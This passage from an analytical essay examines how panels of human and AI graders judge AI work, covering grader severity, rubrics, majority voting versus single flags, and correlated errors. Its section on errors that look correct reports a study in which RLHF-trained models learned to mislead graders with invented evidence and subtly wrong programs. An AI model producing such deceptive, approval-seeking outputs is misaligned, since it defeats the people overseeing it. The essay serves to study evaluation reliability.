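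Having graders mark some of the same items helps separate differences in their severity from differences between the systems. Suppose one grader gives system X's memos an average of 6, and a second gives system Y's memos an average of 4. If the second grader also marks system X's memos and gives them an average of 5, that grader is one point harsher, and the remaining one-point gap is a difference between the systems. If the graders differ only in severity, the first should give system Y's memos an average of 5. If the first gives them a 3 instead, the graders differ in more than severity. Perhaps the first grader particularly dislikes something about system Y's memos.

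The second grader does not need to mark all of system X's memos, but a few are not enough. If the difference between the two graders' marks for the same memo has a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimated gap in severity has a standard error of 2/√*n* with *n* shared memos, which is 1 point for four memos and half a point for 16. Four memos would therefore be too few to detect a one-point gap reliably.

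For pass-or-fail grades, statisticians usually apply the model to the log-odds of a pass:

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *q* − *s*

In a Rasch model, if a memo has a 50% chance of passing with one grader, a grader who is one unit harsher will pass it 27% of the time. The many-facet Rasch model, a widely used version, also handles ordered categories like First Proof's. It can place every grader and item on one scale as long as a chain of shared items connects them. However, each link adds error. If each has a standard error of half a unit, a comparison across four links has a standard error of one unit.

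Graders can differ widely in severity. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two groups of physicians and an AI model made the same 82,500 yes-or-no decisions about whether AI answers met particular criteria. The physician groups said yes 51.0% and 54.3% of the time, and the AI model 36.9%. Because they judged the same answers, these gaps come from the graders. If each had graded a different AI system, the one graded by the AI model would have looked much worse than it was. However, *QEDBench* (2026) reports that AI graders were more lenient than human experts on university-level proofs, raising the average score by up to 0.18.

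First Proof's design protects its comparison of four AI systems from differences in how strict the referees were. All four systems attempted every problem, and the same small pool graded all the solutions to a given problem, so harsh referees for Problem 5 would have marked down every system. The design does not show whether Problem 8 was harder than Problem 7 or had stricter referees, or whether an expert on random equations is a better grader than an expert on matroids. Comparisons across those fields require someone who can grade both. An AI grader could read solutions in every field, but its marks would be a reliable basis for comparison only if it were equally strict in all of them.

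A severity correction, like a proxy score, only compares graders with one another, so it would treat a referee as harsh for rejecting proofs with errors that other referees had missed.

### Length and attention

A grader can know a field well and still miss an error in a long piece of work. First Proof's referees had two days to check up to four solutions, which left as little as about half a day for each. Moskowitz reports that some correct solutions were so strange or clunky that they took hours to decipher. One referee rated a solution to Problem 6 essentially flawless on a technical level but found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

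Length also draws a grader's attention to the routine steps when a solution explains those in detail and is vague about the hard ones. Suppose a grader has three hours for a 12-page proof and spreads the time evenly across the pages. A crucial step that takes up a third of a page gets five minutes. A specialist is more likely to know beforehand where the difficulty lies and can spend an hour there.

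Instead of giving a single overall grade, people can grade every step. This forces them to look at each one and shows where they disagree. The step grades still have to be combined into one verdict, and the obvious ways of doing that can go badly wrong. If one step in a 20-step proof is false, the average grade is 95%, but the proof doesn't work. Requiring every step to pass fixes this but causes more false alarms. A grader who wrongly fails each sound step 2% of the time, independently, will pass an entirely sound 30-step item only 55% of the time (0.98³⁰).

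Zheng and colleagues took a similar approach to long medical answers. Physicians wrote or reviewed 2,500 cases in 36 specialties, and each case had 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two groups of physicians applied the criteria to answers from 11 AI models. One group was mostly residents (80 of 90), and the other was mostly attending physicians, who are more senior (39 of 45). The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for coin tosses.

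Agreement averaged 0.772 across the models and was lower when answers were plausible but left things like emergency thresholds or medication limits implicit. Junior and senior doctors can evidently apply the same detailed rubric with fair consistency. The comparison does not test specialists against generalists, because both groups were physicians and the results do not separate those working in their own specialty.

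A long checklist can also obscure what matters. Each of the 30 criteria has the same weight, whether it concerns a disclaimer or a dangerous drug. In one case, a cancer patient on immunotherapy had suspected lung inflammation. All 11 models omitted the same specialist tests and treatment steps, yet they met 27.6% of the criteria on average. An unmet criterion isn't necessarily a fault. When physicians from leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, they met an average of only 34% of the criteria, or about ten. The researchers therefore gave no credit to answers that met fewer than ten.

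Organizers could also divide a long item among several people. The human proof for Problem 5 was a joint effort, in which some of the mathematicians had the central idea and others knew how to prove the estimates it needed. But graders who each checked only one part of ChatGPT's solution could have missed its error. One could have confirmed that a correct version of the cited theorem exists, while another could have found that the later steps followed if the theorem held everywhere. Finding the error required comparing the two parts, so at least one person should probably read the whole item.

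### Giving a specialist's rubric to someone else

If specialists are scarce, they could write the rubric and others could apply it. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tried this with AI images of six objects. They held workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu, then wrote short rubrics based on the workshops. An image passed only if it met every criterion.

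For each object, the researcher who had led the workshops applied the rubric to 50 new images. A colleague who had not taken part in the workshops then did the same. The last column below shows how often the two would have agreed if the colleague had failed every image without looking.

| Object | Images the workshop leader passed | Agreement with the colleague | Agreement from failing everything |
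| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guide cane | 40% | 64% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 88% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 92% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 94% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 94% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (boat) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Agreement averaged 89%, only 4 percentage points above the 85% that failing everything would have given. The guide cane, the only object with a reasonable balance of good and bad images, had by far the lowest agreement.

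Clearer wording would have prevented some of the disagreements. One criterion required a cane to have white "sections", which the colleague took to mean at least two. Other disagreements came from knowledge that the rubric left out. One criterion ruled out "heavy embellishments" on a Kasavu saree, but the workshop leader knew that participants accepted decoration on the gold border. The colleague allowed none, and the two agreed on that criterion only 58% of the time.

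Only one colleague used each rubric, without example images or a guide to borderline cases, so a better-prepared generalist might do better. But some criteria can't be rewritten to remove the need for expertise. First Proof's rule for minor revisions depends on whether a mathematician in the field could easily repair a gap, and a referee has to know the field to judge that.

### The case for a general checking skill

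Graders can spot some faults without much knowledge of the field. One rejected solution to Problem 4 relied on a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, and attributed it to a proposition in an earlier paper that contained no such result. A careful outsider could have found this by checking the paper. Another solution to the same problem began with two inequalities that could not hold at every scale, because multiplying all the lengths by *c* multiplied one side by *c*⁴ and the other by *c*⁵. A physicist or engineer might well have noticed the mismatch. Five other rejected solutions included explicit statements that they were incomplete.

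In seven of the 19 rejections, then, a reader from outside the field could plausibly have found a decisive fault. Such a reader might even have caught the error in Problem 5 by comparing the solution with its source and noticing the missing "almost", but would still have needed to know that the word mattered.

AI graders provide some indirect evidence. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that on every measure they could construct, AI reviews of articles were better than unusually good reviews by well-paid experts. A general-purpose reviewer can therefore beat specialists. But AI models have absorbed a great deal of specialist knowledge, so the result doesn't show that a person without such knowledge can check work well.

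A direct test would give the same people items from several fields, including their own, with known errors, and ask them to identify each error. A possible model is *Verifying the Verifiers*, in which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) classified the kinds of errors that occur in policy research and measured how many of them AI checkers found. On papers with a single error each, the share of errors found by the best checker rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% in July 2026. A version for human graders would need comparable errors in, say, tax memos and nursing plans.

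The organizer would then correlate graders' accuracy in one field with their accuracy in another. With the 5-point spread in ability from the earlier example and 200 items per field, luck would limit the measured correlation to 0.76 even if skill carried over completely. If the true correlation between the two skills were 0.5, the measured correlation would be 0.38. About 25 graders would be enough to tell these two cases apart reliably. With only 20 items per field, the measured correlations would be 0.24 and 0.12, and the organizer would need about 500 graders.

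A correlation near the top of that range would justify recruiting graders based on one general track record, at least in fields where they can follow the work. If the correlation were near zero, the organizer would need a separate track record for each field, and areas like those in First Proof may never have enough checked items to build one.

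## Errors that look correct, and when more graders make a panel worse

The argument's fourth premise is that combining judges' judgments largely cancels their errors, and the fifth is that the items have not been shaped to look right. The two are closely connected because an error that looks right can fool most of a panel at once. A majority vote is then less likely to catch the error than a single grader is.

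### How training can make errors harder to see

Many AI developers train models partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. If people tend to approve wrong answers that are well argued, the developer unintentionally rewards such answers.

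*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it in two separate runs, one using ratings of such arguments and the other using general preferences from a public chatbot site. In the second task, a model wrote programs. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because graders in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests.

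They then asked 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience to judge the model's outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer, and students had ten minutes per program. Graders approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs from after training, but those outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often graders approved wrong outputs on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

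| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

The graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test a grader wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of graders made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

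When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, so rewarding approval seems to have caused most of the problem. The models were tiny by current standards and the graders had little time, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a professional panel would be misled in 2026. Training on human approval still creates the same incentive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI-written research and adds that AI errors may not resemble the human errors that reviewers are used to finding. This is a prediction about future work, and the paper accepts that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

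### What graders leave unchecked

A 2025 study of doctors suggests that errors in competent-looking text can get past qualified people in their own field. In the study, described in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. If the range of 13 to 15 applies to each faulty draft, as it appears to, a majority vote among the 20 would have approved all four.

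Citations can make an unsupported claim look checked. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a small study with three evaluators and two analysts, an answer from Google's Gemini described the outcomes of a summit that never took place. The credible sources it cited covered the summit's supposed topics, not the event itself. A ChatGPT answer cited an outdated article about the managers of Portugal's health service to support the claim that a reform of the service benefited patients. A grader who only confirmed that these sources existed would have missed both problems.

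Some graders don't even check that a cited source exists. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. A reviewer can usually expose an invented source by searching for its title, so the likeliest explanation is that most reviewers never looked. If so, a sixth reviewer with the same habits would have added little. The sample leaves out rejected papers, so we don't know how often reviewers catch fabricated citations, and *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) finds signs that peer review at language-technology conferences filters out some papers with suspect references.

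*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that verified fabrications in the proceedings of a computing-education conference rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### Twelve experts and 26 altered ratings

To predict how a panel will perform, an organizer needs its graders' catch rate and their false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items they flag. Few studies of human graders report both. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports them for 12 people with teaching experience who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos.

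The experts first rated 12 videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing, using a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI system's ratings and reasons, and recorded how far they agreed with each rating. The researchers had changed some of the AI system's ratings by at least two points. They told the experts that the system could be wrong but didn't mention the changes.

If an agreement score of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the 26 altered ratings and wrongly flagged 10% of the 80 sound ones. They caught 29% of the two-point changes, 41% of the three-point changes and 55% of the four-point changes, which turn the worst possible rating into the best or the best into the worst.

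This task differs from grading AI work. The experts were checking an AI system's opinion of a video, so the error was an altered number, not a mistake in a piece of work. They had already rated the same videos themselves and could compare the AI's opinion with their own. Dong and colleagues also kept only alterations that someone could identify from the video without outside knowledge. All of this should have made errors easier to catch than in a long legal memo.

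On the other hand, ratings are partly a matter of taste, and an expert might have tolerated a rating they wouldn't have given. One researcher decided which ratings were correct after reading the experts' ratings, their discussion and the AI system's comments. The experts needed a degree and some teaching experience but no background in each video's subject, so many were closer to generalists than specialists. The 44% and 10% are therefore useful for a worked example, but they don't estimate how well professionals catch AI errors in general.

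### Majority votes and single flags

Suppose every grader on a panel has these two rates and the graders err independently. If *p* is the catch rate, a majority of three flags a faulty item when two or all three of them do:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.41

A majority vote of three graders catches slightly fewer faults than one grader, and a majority vote of nine catches fewer still. The table compares majority voting with rules that need fewer flags.

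| Rule | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One grader | 44% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 41% | 3% |
| Majority of nine | 36% | 0.1% |
| Any flag from three | 82% | 27% |
| Any flag from nine | over 99% | 61% |
| At least three flags from nine | 84% | 5% |

To see why majority voting gets worse, take a panel of 2*m* + 1 graders and add two more. The newcomers can change the result only if the vote was one short of a majority or had a majority of one. In the first case, *m* graders have flagged the faulty item, and the panel now catches it if both newcomers flag it too. In the second, *m* + 1 have flagged it, and the panel now misses it if neither newcomer does. Subtracting the chance of the second change from the chance of the first gives

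*C* [*p*(1 − *p*)]ᵐ⁺¹ (2*p* − 1)

where *C* is the number of ways to choose *m* graders from 2*m* + 1. Everything except the last bracket is positive, so the newcomers improve the majority's catch rate if *p* is above 50% and reduce it if *p* is below 50%. This is the condition in Condorcet's jury theorem, named after the 18th-century French mathematician who studied the accuracy of majority votes.

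In this condition, *p* is the share of faulty items a grader catches, which can be below 50% even when the grader's overall accuracy is high. If 10% of items are faulty, one grader in the example is right about 85% of the time and a majority of nine about 93% of the time. The larger panel is more accurate because it almost never rejects sound work, even though it catches fewer faults. Approving every item unread would be right 90% of the time. An organizer who mainly fears rejecting good work might reasonably prefer the majority of nine, but it is the wrong choice for one who needs to find dangerous mistakes.

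Majority voting also widens the gap in catch rates between obvious and subtle errors. If one grader catches 55% of four-point changes and 29% of two-point changes, a majority of nine such graders would catch 62% of the four-point changes but only 9% of the two-point changes.

Training that rewards an AI model for approval can lower each grader's chance of catching a wrong answer from above 50% to below it. In the first row of the table from Wen and colleagues, graders caught 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% after it. A majority of nine independent graders with those rates would catch 71% before and 17% after, a drop of 54 points compared with 24 for a single grader.

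### Finding an error is a search

If one flag is enough, an error escapes only when every grader misses it. With *n* independent graders, the panel's catch rate is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and its false-alarm rate has the same form, with the individual false-alarm rate in place of *p*. Each additional grader raises both. The catch rate has no 50% threshold, so even graders who find only one fault in ten improve the search.

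Averaging nine forecasters' probabilities cancels some of the error because all nine are estimating the same thing. But when only one of nine graders finds a gap in a proof, the other eight haven't estimated whether that gap exists, and may never have looked at that step. A majority vote still counts their failure to notice the gap as eight votes for the proof.

However, an organizer can't trust every flag. In the example, a faulty item has about a 4% chance of getting exactly one flag from nine graders, while a sound item has a 39% chance. If 10% of all items are faulty, only about 1% of the items with exactly one flag are faulty. An organizer who knew only the number of flags would be right to ignore a single one.

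Graders therefore need to say what is wrong and where, so that someone can check the claim. Checking a reported gap usually takes much less time than finding it, but the checks can still add up. If ten of 100 items are faulty, nine graders would together flag about 65 items, 55 of them sound. Requiring three graders to flag an item would reduce the number to about 13, including eight of the ten faulty items, but it would also discard a warning from the only specialist who understood the problem.

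In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing some statements and deleting others. The best AI reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the reviewers together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different reviewers.

The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some of those that didn't match a planted error probably identified real faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not determine how many were false alarms. A person would have to read all 512 to find out. Finding errors may soon take fewer systems, because the best AI checker in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's test came close to a perfect score.

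### Errors that the whole panel misses

All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's experiment were omissions. In one paper, for example, he deleted the disclosures about preregistration (publishing a study plan in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. If the 11 systems with published scores had missed errors independently, the expected number of errors missed by all 11 would have been about 0.02 out of 100. The actual number was seven because some errors were hard for every system.

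Shared blind spots limit how many faults a panel of similar graders can find. Suppose 20% of faults are invisible to everyone on a panel, and each grader independently catches 55% of the rest. Each grader catches 44% of all faults, as before. But if a flag from any one grader is enough, three graders now catch 73% of faults instead of 82%, and nine catch 80% instead of over 99%. Adding more graders of the same kind can't raise the panel's catch rate above 80%.

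In a study of physics marking, five AI graders all made the same error on some answers. For *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five AI models from five companies marked 1,151 answers that an older model, GPT-3.5, had written to school and textbook questions. All five gave full marks to 13 answers whose human reference mark was zero.

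All 13 were short numerical answers worth one mark, with sensible units and a believable size. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 answered about 4.2 million newtons, which is the force from the water alone. The expected answer, 28 million, also includes the force from the air above the water. Averaging the five marks, taking a majority vote and looking for dissent would each have given full marks.

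The comparison favored the human markers, because they had the official answers and the AI graders did not. The human reference mark was normally the majority verdict of three people. When Yeadon and colleagues also gave the AI graders the official answers, these cases fell from 13 to two. The study therefore shows that graders built by different companies can all be fooled when they lack the same information, but not that people are better at spotting wrong physics.

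The official answers may be debatable too. In another of the 13 cases, GPT-3.5 calculated that a man would evaporate 2.76 kg of water, and the official answer was 2.59 kg. Using water's heat of evaporation at its boiling point instead of at body temperature would produce about this gap.

Giving all the graders the same answer key removes one shared weakness but creates another if the key is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues tested this by putting errors in the solutions, such as a changed sign or a number multiplied by ten. The average error in the five graders' combined mark was 13% of the available marks with no solution and 32% with a corrupted one. On five questions worth more than one mark, all five graders gave zero to answers that the human markers had considered fully correct.

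Rubrics can have a similar effect. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted medical errors into AI answers and had AI graders score both versions. The scores often stayed the same, particularly when the rubric's writers could not have anticipated the error. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored as well as the safe version. A second grader using the same rubric would have no more reason to deduct marks for the dose than the first.

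Changing how graders search for errors can help when adding votes does not. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), AI graders compared clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. They were good at telling a sound note from one with an added or altered fact, but close to chance when the note was missing a fact. Having them vote didn't solve the problem. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped more. One version of this method caught 37% of the notes with omissions, with 6% false alarms.

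Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so people may not share this blind spot, though they have others. Before seeing the AI system's ratings, all 12 experts in the teaching-video study had accepted a biology video's claim that DNA replicates during prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. DNA replicates before that division begins. The AI system caught the mistake. One expert commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge.

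Disagreement among graders is a fairly good warning sign on physics questions with one right answer. Yeadon and colleagues found that the 20% of answers on which the AI graders disagreed most accounted for 59% of the total marking error, so having a person check those would be worthwhile. But this would miss the 13 answers to which all five graders gave full marks. An organizer can find such errors only by also checking some of the answers on which all the graders agree.

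### Whether forecasters face the same problem

One could object that forecasters also work with misleading evidence. Governments hide troop movements, companies publish flattering figures, and a false report can mislead thousands of forecasters at once. Forecasting crowds still do well, so plausible errors may be no special threat to grading panels.

Forecasters can share errors, and a crowd would probably do badly on questions where someone had deceived most of its members. But in the Good Judgment Project data that Wang and colleagues analyzed, the majority was right at least 90% of the time, so deception rarely misled most of the forecasters. In the examples from medicine and teaching, by contrast, individual graders missed more than half of the faults.

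Deceiving forecasters also doesn't change the event they are predicting, whereas training may have shaped the text that a grader has to judge. The closest equivalent in forecasting would be an opponent who could study thousands of past forecasts and adjust the evidence to exploit the forecasters' habits.

Forecasters also find out when evidence has misled them, because those who believed a false report get a bad score. They then count for less in the combined forecast and can become more suspicious of similar reports. A grader who approves a plausible error may never find out, and if the developer trains on that grade, similar errors become more likely. Where a reliable check exists, developers can reward correctness directly, which makes grading much more like forecasting.

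## Combining several grades into one verdict

In the two seasons of the Good Judgment Project that *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* covers, a plain average of the probabilities forecasters gave in polls was less accurate than the prediction market. The team polls beat the market only when the researchers combined them with a more elaborate formula. Anyone modeling a grading panel on the tournament therefore needs to know which parts of that formula a panel can use.

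### The Good Judgment Project's formula

Atanasov and colleagues describe the fourth-season version, which combined the forecasts on each open question once a day.

It first kept only recent forecasts, roughly the latest 20% from the larger crowd's teams and the latest 73% from the elite teams.

It then took a weighted average, in which the forecaster with the best record got about 16 times the weight of the median forecaster in the larger crowd and about 13 times in the elite teams. Forecasters also got more weight for updating often, spending more time on the site, and scoring well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, but these factors mattered less.

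Finally, it extremized the average, moving it away from 50%. If *p* is the average and *a* is an exponent, the new probability is

*p*ᵃ / [*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ]

An exponent of 1 leaves the average unchanged. The project used 1.5 for the larger crowd, which turns an average of 0.70 into 0.586 / (0.586 + 0.164), or 0.78. It used 1.32 for the elite teams, which turns 0.70 into 0.75.

The researchers chose all these settings before the season began, using the values that would have worked best on questions from earlier seasons.

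The formula helped less than selecting elite forecasters did. It improved the larger crowd's Brier score by 11% and the elite teams' by 6%. A plain average of the elite forecasts beat the full formula applied to the larger crowd. Atanasov and colleagues report a margin of 15%, though their published scores imply 18%.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why good forecasters needed the formula less. It divides forecasting error into noise (random error), bias (error in a consistent direction) and missing information. Plain averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. When untrained people working alone made forecasts a month before a question resolved, less noise improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. Averaging lost about 0.02 of that gain because the average was too close to 50% and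 diluted some of what individuals knew. Among superforecasters, most of the remaining disagreement seemed to be noise. Simply averaging their forecasts did as well as methods that used their past scores, except shortly before a question resolved.

### What a panel would need for each step

Dropping old forecasts makes sense because news arrives while a question is open. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the tournament's second year, elite forecasters' average score went from 0.25 in a question's first week to 0.07 in its last (lower is better). A legal memo doesn't change after a grader reads it, so a later grade isn't more accurate just because it is later. If a grader revises a grade after a colleague points out a fault, the organizer should use the revised grade because it takes the fault into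 account.

Weights require accuracy records, which most panels lack. Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, notes that the best weights are typically unknown and that estimating them reliably takes past data. Even perfect records might not change a small panel's verdicts. Suppose graders give yes-or-no verdicts, err independently, are equally good at recognizing sound and faulty items, and see equal numbers of each. The best weight for a grader who is right with probability *a* is then

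ln[*a* / (1 − *a*)]

If graders make errors independently, the best weight for each grader's vote is the natural log of the odds that the grader is right. This weight is 2.20 for a grader who is right 90% of the time and 1.39 for one who is right 80% of the time. On a panel with one 90% grader and two 80% graders, the two weaker graders have a combined weight of 2.77 and can outvote the stronger one, so the best weighted vote is the same as a majority vote. The strongest grader should overrule the other two only if that grader is right more than 94% of the time.

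Copying the tournament's weights could be harmful on a small panel because one grader could control the verdicts. If one member of a nine-person panel had 16 times the weight of each other member, that person would hold two-thirds of the total weight and decide every yes-or-no verdict alone. In a crowd of 430, the same weight would give one person only a small share.

Extremizing is harder to assess because it corrects two problems, which *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* separates. First, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. A person who should say 95% can be at most five points too high but can be far too low, so random errors pull the average toward 50%. Taking the median avoids this. Second, forecasters hedge because each has only part of the evidence, while the group has more.

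The second problem depends on how much evidence people share. Suppose a proof starts with a 50% chance of being valid, and two graders each put the chance at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If they relied on separate evidence, the odds multiply:

(7/3)² = 5.4

which is a probability of 84%. If they relied on the same evidence, the answer is still 70%. The first case calls for an exponent of 2 and the second for an exponent of 1.

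Graders all read the same output, which is a reason not to extremize their average (move it closer to 0% or 100%), but they bring different knowledge to it. If one accountant doubts a valuation because a formula is wrong and another because a tax rate is out of date, together they have more reason for doubt than either has alone. That isn't true if both noticed the same wrong formula. The accountants could state the same probabilities in both cases, so the organizer has to read their reasons to know how far to extremize.

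*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* points out that, strictly speaking, the organizer should adjust the average away from a prior probability, which need not be 50%. Suppose 90% of a panel's items are sound, and the graders, who know this, give one item an average chance of 70% of being sound. They evidently have some reason to doubt it. The tournament's formula, which adjusts away from 50%, would nevertheless raise the item's chance to 78% with an exponent of 1.5. Applying the same exponent to the change in odds from the 90% prior lowers it to 54%.

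Extremizing also requires choosing an exponent, and *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* treats this extra freedom as a reason for skepticism. The tournament had resolved questions on which to fit the exponent, but a panel without checked items would have to guess it.

Many panels can skip extremizing. Pushing an average away from 50% never moves it across 50% or changes the order of two items, so it doesn't affect verdicts that depend on which side of 50% the average falls, and it doesn't affect rankings. Extremizing matters when someone uses the probability itself, for example to decide whether an item is risky enough to justify an expensive audit.

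### How many independent graders a panel is worth

Averaging reduces noise only to the extent that graders make different errors. Suppose *k* graders mark an item, their errors all have the variance *v*, and the errors of any two graders have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average error is

*v*[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*

With *n* independent graders it would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent graders:

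*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Nine graders whose errors correlate at 0.5 reduce noise only as much as 1.8 independent graders would. Hiring more hardly helps, since the effective number of graders can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. In this example, the limit is 2.

| Correlation between errors | 3 graders | 9 graders | 100 graders | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
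| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The best measurements come from panels of AI graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine AI models make judgments such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. On the main dataset, their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy raised the figure only to 72.2%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. However, people often disagree about these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

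Kohli also estimated that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. The calculation draws labels at random from everyone who judged an item and doesn't follow individuals from one item to the next, so it can't detect two people who repeatedly make the same mistakes because they had the same training. Labels from three tax accountants at one firm could be worth much less than the estimate suggests.

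Adding diverse but weak graders is a poor substitute for finding good ones, because a high effective number of independent judges doesn't make a panel accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several groups of AI judges on the same 400 pairs of answers. Ten judges built from small open models were equivalent to 3.75 independent judges, while three leading models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.4. Yet the three leading models' majority vote was right 93% of the time, against 60% for the ten small models (counting ties as wrong).

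A panel with a low effective number of judges can still be useful. The 21 AI judges in *SynthAVE* (2026) were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still outperformed each of its members.

The number of independent observations matters most when an organizer uses votes as evidence that one AI system is better than another. Ten graders who each judge 100 items produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues tested many comparisons of this size in two ways. In up to 28% of them, the difference was statistically significant when they treated every vote as independent, but not when they treated each item as one observation.

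### Taste, quality and factual errors

The best method also depends on what the graders are judging. If ten people split six to four over which of two teaching videos is more engaging, the split may reflect differences in taste rather than errors that averaging could remove. The organizer should choose graders who resemble the intended audience and report the split. Discussion could make the result worse, because persuading the four would create an agreement that the audience doesn't share.

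Averaging is better suited to ratings of quality, such as a mark out of 10 for how clearly a memo is written. Graders may broadly agree on what clarity is but give different marks because some are harsher or because their marks vary from day to day. Once the organizer has corrected for harshness, averaging reduces the remaining noise.

A median is safer than a mean when some marks may be careless. If five graders give a memo 7, 7, 6, 8 and 2, the mean is 6 and the median is 7. If the 2 was a typing error, the median is better. But the fifth grader may have discovered that the memo depends on a decision a higher court has overturned. The mean would then understate the problem, and the median would not reflect it at all. Satopää and colleagues found that discarding the highest and lowest forecasts could help when averaging the probabilities of untrained people but made almost no difference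 with superforecasters. A panel of skilled graders should ask the reason for an outlying mark before discarding it.

If a grader objects that a court has overturned a decision, the organizer should have someone look it up rather than take a vote, because most of the voters wouldn't have checked.

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction when advising how to label records of what AI systems did. They consider one careful grader enough for objective features, such as whether a tool worked, though more graders can guard against lapses of attention. They recommend several graders for subjective features, such as tone. The organizer can combine those grades with a majority vote, a statistical model of the graders, or the Delphi method, in which people revise their judgments over several rounds after seeing a summary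 of the group's views.

This advice suits facts that are easy to check once someone looks. A gap in a proof is as objective as a failed tool, but a careful reader can miss it, so one grader isn't enough.

### Discussion and training

The tournament provides some of the best evidence on whether people should talk before they judge. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, alone while seeing the distribution of other people's forecasts, or in teams. They also randomly assigned some forecasters to a training module of about 45 minutes. The most effective version taught them to consider how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

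Team members discussed their reasoning on a website. The table shows individuals' average Brier scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question.

| | Year 1, untrained | Year 1, trained | Year 2, untrained | Year 2, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 | not tested | not tested |
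| In a team | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

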